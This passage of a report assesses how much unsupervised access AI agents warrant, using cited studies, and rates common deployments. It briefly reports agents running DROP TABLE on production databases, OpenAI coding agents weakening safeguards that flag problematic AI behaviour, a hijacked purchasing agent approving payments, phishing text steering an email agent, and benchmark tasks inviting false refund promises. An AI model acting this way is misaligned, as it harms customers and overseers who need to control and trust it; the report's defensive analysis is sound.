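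Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Failure had no consequences in these tests, and Anthropic cautions that a task's difficulty for a person isn't directly comparable to an agent's running time. A model that succeeds half the time is useful for writing code that people will test, but it would be dangerous to give it write access to a production database.

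*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that reliability has improved more slowly than capability, which is a reason to doubt the claim. Newer models may be more reliable, but a model's performance on a good run is still a poor guide to how much unsupervised access it should have.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When users had at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91–92% of sessions succeeded at least partly. Only 28–33% reached "verified success", which required firm evidence such as passing tests, though many of the others may have succeeded without it. The company couldn't observe whether anyone later used the work or had to repair it, so the follow-up doesn't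 settle the question either.

The claim is most convincing for longer runs on work that can be undone. If an agent can work for five minutes in a sandbox, it may well be reasonable to let it work there for an hour. But neither study measures how much harm agents do when they get wider credentials, so the studies don't support giving the retailer's agent more access to production.

### Expansion that nobody decided on

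The rise in automatic approval comes from many users' separate choices, so an employer may never have decided that its agents should work without approval, or even know that they do. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a design decision, but it can also increase unintentionally.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case from an unnamed organisation. Three developers on one team had turned off approval for their coding agents' commands because the requests interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a whole table, on production systems.

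Both tables were temporary, and the developers had recently created them and meant to rebuild them. A review found that the deletions matched the intended work and that no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from the customer table before the command ran.

The danger came from the two conditions together. An agent confined to a development database could have destroyed only test data, even without approvals. If approvals had been required, a developer would at least have seen the command before it reached production. Together, the conditions gave the agents the permissions of the fourth stage without the limits, and before anyone had looked at a record. An organisation that reviewed only harmful incidents would have closed the case because no harm had been done.

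Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only production access by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a production database. They work for a company that sells security technology for coding agents, and the records behind the case are confidential. The case shows how such an exposure can arise but not how common it is.

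Expanding an agent's access deliberately, rather than letting it drift, leaves a record of the change. In *The Agentic Company OS*, a version-controlled file that agents can't edit records the stage for each kind of task, so anyone can see who changed it and when. In its guide, the World Economic Forum similarly asks organisations to define in advance which changes take an agent outside its intended use, to prevent what it calls "silent scope creep".

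The file can still be wrong if someone adds a credential elsewhere. Salomon and colleagues therefore want the organisation to keep the problem open until it has retested every affected setup. For the retailer, that means having each developer's agent try to delete a dummy production table and confirming that the database blocks the deletion or that a person has to approve it.

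## Common deployments judged by these criteria

The table rates nine common uses of agents. Two uses can deserve different ratings even if the same model does both equally well. "Reasonable now" means the agent can do the work without a person approving each step. "With approval" means a person must approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. "Not yet" means an organisation should not give agents this job for now, although a narrower version may be fine.

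| Use | Who notices an error | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the harm | Least access that gives value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and incident triage | The engineer who acts on the report | Yes, apart from lost time | Engineers, and customers if a fault lasts longer | Read logs, code and recent changes | Reasonable now |
| Questions over internal documents | The employee who asks, if they open the source | Yes, until someone acts on the answer | Employees and anyone their decision affects | Read what that employee can already open | Reasonable now |
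| Code on a branch that a person merges | Tests and the reviewer | Yes, before the merge | Developers, and customers after the merge | Write to one branch and run tests in a sandbox | Reasonable now |
| Drafted customer replies | The employee who sends the reply | Yes, before sending | The employee, and the customer after sending | Read one customer's messages and orders | Reasonable now |
| Replies and refunds sent automatically | The customer, if anyone | Replies no, refunds seldom | Customers and the retailer | Answer routine questions and pay small refunds | With approval, except routine replies and small refunds |
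| Production infrastructure changes | Monitoring software, often within minutes | Settings usually, deletions often not | Everyone who uses the service | Propose changes for an engineer to apply | With approval |
| Payments and trading | Whoever checks the account, after the money has gone | Payments seldom, trades only by trading again | The organisation, its clients and its payees | Prepare payments or orders for a person | Payments with approval, trading not yet |
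| Preparation of medical insurance requests | Clinic staff before submission, or the insurer much later | The draft yes, delayed treatment no | The patient | Read one patient's relevant records and write a draft | With approval |
| Personal email agent with deletion rights | The owner, perhaps months later | For a limited time, if at all | The owner and the people who wrote to them | Read, label and archive | Not yet |

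In all four uses that are reasonable now, somebody reads the agent's output before it affects anyone outside the organisation. The verdicts depend on this person knowing enough to recognise a mistake and having time to look for one.

### Why a success rate does not settle a verdict

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

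OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise. The success charts in its September report left out uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed human intervention.

Agents succeed more often at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, but a monitoring failure can do more harm. A failed attempt at serving code matters little if it stays on a branch and a test exposes the fault. A missed problem in a training run could waste days of expensive computing if nobody else is watching. The 79% figure therefore supports using an agent as an extra monitor, but it doesn't show that the agent can replace the existing one.

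The value of an agent with a low success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a coding task would take an engineer three hours at $60 an hour, and each attempt by the agent costs $20. At a 25% success rate, an attempt saves $45 of the engineer's time on average. Subtracting the agent's cost leaves $25, enough to pay for 25 minutes of checking. At a 46% success rate, the remainder would pay for about an hour. OpenAI's researchers seem to think agents are worth the time spent checking them. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that they complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop", but that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

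A success rate also leaves out any harm an agent does, including harm done while completing the task. Jarmak cites the AgentS4D benchmark, in which the agent completed the task in 66% of 6,560 runs but also did something that met a preset definition of unsafe. A deployer who counted only completed tasks would have recorded those runs as successes. The benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary work, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

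Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured success and errors separately for a customer service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. They trained an openly available model on past service conversations. On 559 simulated cases, the share it handled correctly rose from 79.0% to 93.0%. A separate inspection of the simulated conversations confirmed errors in 5.59% of cases before the training and 6.42% after. The difference is about five cases, too few to show that the model got worse, but the large gain in success brought no reduction in confirmed errors.

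A low error rate can be just as misleading. One experimental version of the Keeta model had confirmed errors in only 1.88% of cases because it handed customers to a person in its first reply. It completed 15.1% of cases correctly.

### Software work at twelve companies

For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company at the most advanced level it had built into its normal work.

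| Level | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants, for example to write or explain code | 7 |
| 2 | Agents do specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents pass parts of a job to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

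The Level 2 companies used agents to analyse logs and faults, review code and write documentation. People, tests or other safeguards checked the results before anyone relied on them, and no participant from these companies described an agent that completed a whole stage of development alone. One company reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. These first-hand reports support the verdicts on triage and on code that a person merges.

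Four barriers kept companies from going further:

- The information an agent needs is scattered across code, requirements, regulations and other documents, and there may be more than a model can take in at once.
- Models do worse with a company's own programming languages, hardware and internal terms, which are rare in their training data.
- The same request can produce different results, and tests can't establish that a result does what people intended.
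- Confidentiality rules may require a company to run the model on its own premises, which often means using a smaller and less capable one.

A local model keeps data inside the company but may make more mistakes. It is a good choice when the worst likely error is a leak. But if the main risk is a wrong answer that nobody checks, the company may be safer using a stronger model and giving it less sensitive data.

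Scattered information also limits which questions an agent can reliably answer from internal documents. At one company, a standard search-based system worked for direct questions about well-organised documents, but not for complex questions that spanned requirements, architecture, regulations and code. An employee who asks how many days of parental leave she gets can check the answer on the cited page, but if she asks whether a product meets every relevant regulation, no single page will show that the agent missed one.

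In four of the 12 companies, experiments had gone further than normal practice. One company in a safety-regulated field used agents to assess the risks of possible malfunctions and produce a table of requirements, and a person did the final evaluation. It couldn't use the agents for safety work because that required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and the company couldn't provide these for a system whose results varied.

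The study has a small sample that probably leans towards companies interested in AI, since the researchers recruited through professional networks. At four of the large companies, they spoke to only one person. The findings resemble those of Pan and colleagues from 2025, and neither study can show how much harm human supervision prevented.

Checking code takes time, and two participants said that for complex or specialised tasks it was quicker to write the code themselves than to check and debug an agent's version line by line. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of whether an agent's code is good enough to merge. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The score combines many criteria and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one, so it isn't the percentage of changes that were acceptable. Cognition, which sells a coding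 agent, says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. A reviewer who knows the project can catch such faults even when every test passes.

The reviewer's knowledge also matters for the rest of the work. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, about half the rate of users with at least intermediate expertise. The analysis compared similar kinds of work, but experts may still have chosen tasks that suited the agent better. A retailer would be wise to let only people who understand a program merge an agent's changes to it.

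Changes to safeguards need the closest review. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The retailer can require a second reviewer whenever an agent's branch alters tests, access rules or monitoring.

An agent that needs approval before changing production infrastructure can still do most of the work. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

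### Automatic replies and refunds

Nobody at the retailer reads an automatic reply before the customer does, as they would a draft. If the agent can also pay refunds, its mistakes cost money. *CARE* is useful evidence because Keeta's agent serves real customers in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong, and has tools for refunds, compensation and cancellations.

Jiang and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on its own confirmed mistakes. After five rounds, inspection confirmed errors in 11 of the 559 simulated cases (1.97%), compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model that Keeta wanted to replace. The new model handled slightly fewer cases correctly, 94.1% against 96.8%. Real customers gave the two models similar satisfaction ratings. Satisfaction with the new model was 3.3 percentage points lower in conversations about refunds and compensation, but few customers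 had rated those.

These figures come mostly from the company's own staff, and they don't include the cost of wrong refunds. Some of the errors concerned language or service quality, not money. The inspection may also have missed errors, and the team hasn't yet measured how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones. Before a new version replaces the old one, it has to match the old one's combined score in simulation, go through a live comparison and get a person's approval. These steps check the model's general performance but not each refund.

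A cap on each refund does more to limit the loss. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 1,000 refunds a month and 20 of them are mistakes. With a $25 cap, the retailer loses at most $500 a month. Without a cap, it loses $16,000 if the mistaken refunds are for garden furniture and average $800. The retailer can let the agent pay small refunds on orders that its records confirm, and send larger ones to an employee.

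A cap doesn't protect a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses. The retailer could let the agent grant small refunds but have it send every proposed refusal to an employee for review. If the agent proposed 100 refusals a month and an employee spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take three hours and twenty minutes a month.

An agent's replies to customers can cause trouble even if it has no refund tool. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no tool can issue one. In another, a customer claims in a comment that an employee already agreed to a full refund. An agent could make a false promise in either case. The retailer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software insert the refund's status from the payment system, instead of having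 the agent write it.

The best evidence on customers' experience comes from a randomised experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an agent that handled standard requests, and the others answered everything themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

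The effect depended on whether a worker took over, and why. The next table compares chats started by the agent with similar chats that people handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software called a worker because the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
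| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Workers rescued chats with technical problems fairly well, but this took extra time. They did much worse after software had detected customer frustration, replying more slowly and sending fewer messages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of repairing a conversation that had already gone wrong. Part of the difference may have another cause, because the comparison customers had similar requests but may not have been frustrated.

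The 2024 agent was weaker than current ones, so the size of these effects may be out of date. Late intervention is probably still a problem, since the problem depends partly on how people behave. A button that lets customers reach a person at any time would be better than waiting for software to detect anger. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) makes the related proposal of keeping routine requests fast and adding control only for difficult ones, though it was tested on benchmarks rather than with live customers.

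### Medical insurance requests

In the United States, an insurer may require a clinic to get permission, called prior authorisation, before it will pay for care such as a scan or an operation. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for patients, cites an estimate that prior authorisation takes about 13 hours of physician and staff time each week. An agent could save some of that time by finding the relevant records and writing the request.

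*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) evaluated letters written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45 invented cases that physicians had checked. The letters were clinically strong but often lacked details an insurer needs, such as billing codes and how long the authorisation should last. A doctor who read only for medical accuracy could therefore approve a letter that the insurer would send back.

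Ordinary software can check that a letter contains a billing code and a duration, and staff can check that both are correct. The doctor should confirm the medical claims, since the letter makes them on the doctor's behalf. *BABA-Bench* points out that sending records to the wrong party and submitting an appeal are both irreversible, so the clinic's software should take the insurer's address from a fixed list and leave submission to staff. The agent therefore does not need access to submit anything.

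The main difficulty is that a mistake may stay hidden until it has delayed treatment, a problem Pan and colleagues described with one team's insurance agent. A clinic can shorten the delay by tracking every request and following up with the insurer after a few days. But the insurer's eventual approval can't undo a month of untreated pain, so this job needs human approval even though the agent only writes a draft.

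This verdict doesn't cover an agent that decides requests for an insurer. *CHI-Bench* (2026) simulates an insurer's process in which a nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or pass a case they can't approve to a physician for review. An agent could reasonably gather evidence for both, but a clinician should make any decision to refuse, because a refusal can deny someone care.

### Payments and trading

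Before a business payment goes out, software can usually compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, confirm that the bank account belongs to a known supplier, and hold anything that doesn't match. An agent can prepare each batch of payments and investigate the mismatches, while an employee approves the total and any new payee.

The danger grows when the agent can also change the records used for checking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent's own account made the changes. An agent that prepares payments therefore shouldn't be able to edit suppliers' bank details or approve its own batch.

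Trading is harder to justify. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 instead of 1,000. Nobody can cancel the completed trade, so the firm has to sell the extra 9,000 shares at whatever price it can get. If the price has fallen by 2%, the mistake costs $9,000 plus fees.

If the price has risen by 2%, the same mistake makes $9,000. Bad decisions can therefore look good for months, so trading results are poor evidence for giving an agent more freedom. Tests on past prices can also mislead, because a model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Conventional trading programs have run for decades without a person approving each trade, but they follow fixed rules that people can examine and test.

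A firm could still give an agent a $500 account with no ability to borrow, which would limit the loss and might teach the firm something. For larger sums or clients' money, the agent can research investments and draft orders, but it shouldn't place them by itself yet.

### A personal email agent that can delete

Permission to delete messages adds very little to what the email agent can do for its owner, since archiving also removes a message from the inbox and the owner can still find it later. Saving a little storage isn't worth the chance of losing a contract or a photograph, even though the owner bears most of the harm and has chosen to take the risk.

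The OpenClaw user who lost more than 200 emails saw the deletions happening, but an owner may also notice too late to recover the messages. For example, if a mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days and the agent deletes a receipt in March, the owner may not find out until preparing a tax return the following January.

Email also brings in text from strangers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that instructions in a phishing email could make an email agent download malware. An attacker who got into one of the owner's accounts might also use such instructions to make the agent delete the security warnings.

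Letting the agent delete email would be reasonable if the mail service let it move messages to the bin but not empty the bin, and kept them there for a year. That would make deletion almost the same as archiving. Until then, the agent can suggest a list of messages for the owner to delete.

### Health and finance agents already in use

Taken literally, the six agencies' limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would exclude several uses that the table allows. Insurance requests contain medical records, and even a support agent reads customers' names and addresses. The limit would also exclude agents that companies already use. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports live comparison tests of five such agents. One compares instalment plans for customers with overdue personal loans and guides them through the options.

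The best version of the loan agent scored 40 percentage points higher on customer satisfaction than the version it was tested against, and slightly more customers solved their problem without staff. Four of the five agents scored within about 1 to 10 points of expert human staff. These are substantial results from real customers, but a borrower may be happy with an instalment plan without knowing that a cheaper one was available, so a satisfaction score won't reveal the agent's mistake.

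An agent isn't necessarily safe just because it is in use. But a complete ban also has drawbacks. If clinics can't use agents to prepare requests, staff keep spending hours on that paperwork, and they make mistakes too.

The agencies' limit covers two risks, disclosure of sensitive data and harmful actions, that call for different controls. A clinic can reduce both considerably by giving an agent only one patient's records, no web access and no way to submit a request. The literal limit is a sensible default for organisations that can't enforce such controls, but it is too strict for those that can.

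### People who never agreed to the risk

A looser reading of "low-risk" can make the opposite mistake by counting only the risk to the organisation. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the retailer keeps $60 that it owes, and the error looks like a saving in its accounts. The expected-loss formula gives a sensible answer only if *H*, the full harm, includes losses to customers, patients and other outsiders.

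Approval may not protect people outside the organisation, because the reviewer works for it. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator tells the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say instead that the request is with Finance, though nobody has sent it there. A reviewer who follows the same policy would approve the false reply.

Outsiders may also have no practical way to avoid the agent. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, planned to introduce prior authorisation with AI and human clinical review for selected services in 2026. A patient who needs an operation can't easily switch to an insurer with a better agent. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) accepts that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and unsafe treatment, but warns that if used poorly it can delay care and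 create inequities that are "hard to see and harder to reverse".

Organisations can't rely on complaints to find such errors. At Taobao, only 17% of chats received a rating, and a customer who doesn't know the rules can't report that the agent misapplied them. Staff should check a random sample of all finished cases. Organisations should also tell people that they are dealing with an agent, offer a quick way to reach a person, and put right any loss the agent causes.

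The loan agent is reasonable if ordinary software calculates the instalment plans, so that the agent can't invent terms, and if borrowers can talk to a person before accepting a plan. If the agent could set the terms itself, the lender should have an employee approve each offer, even if borrowers seem satisfied.
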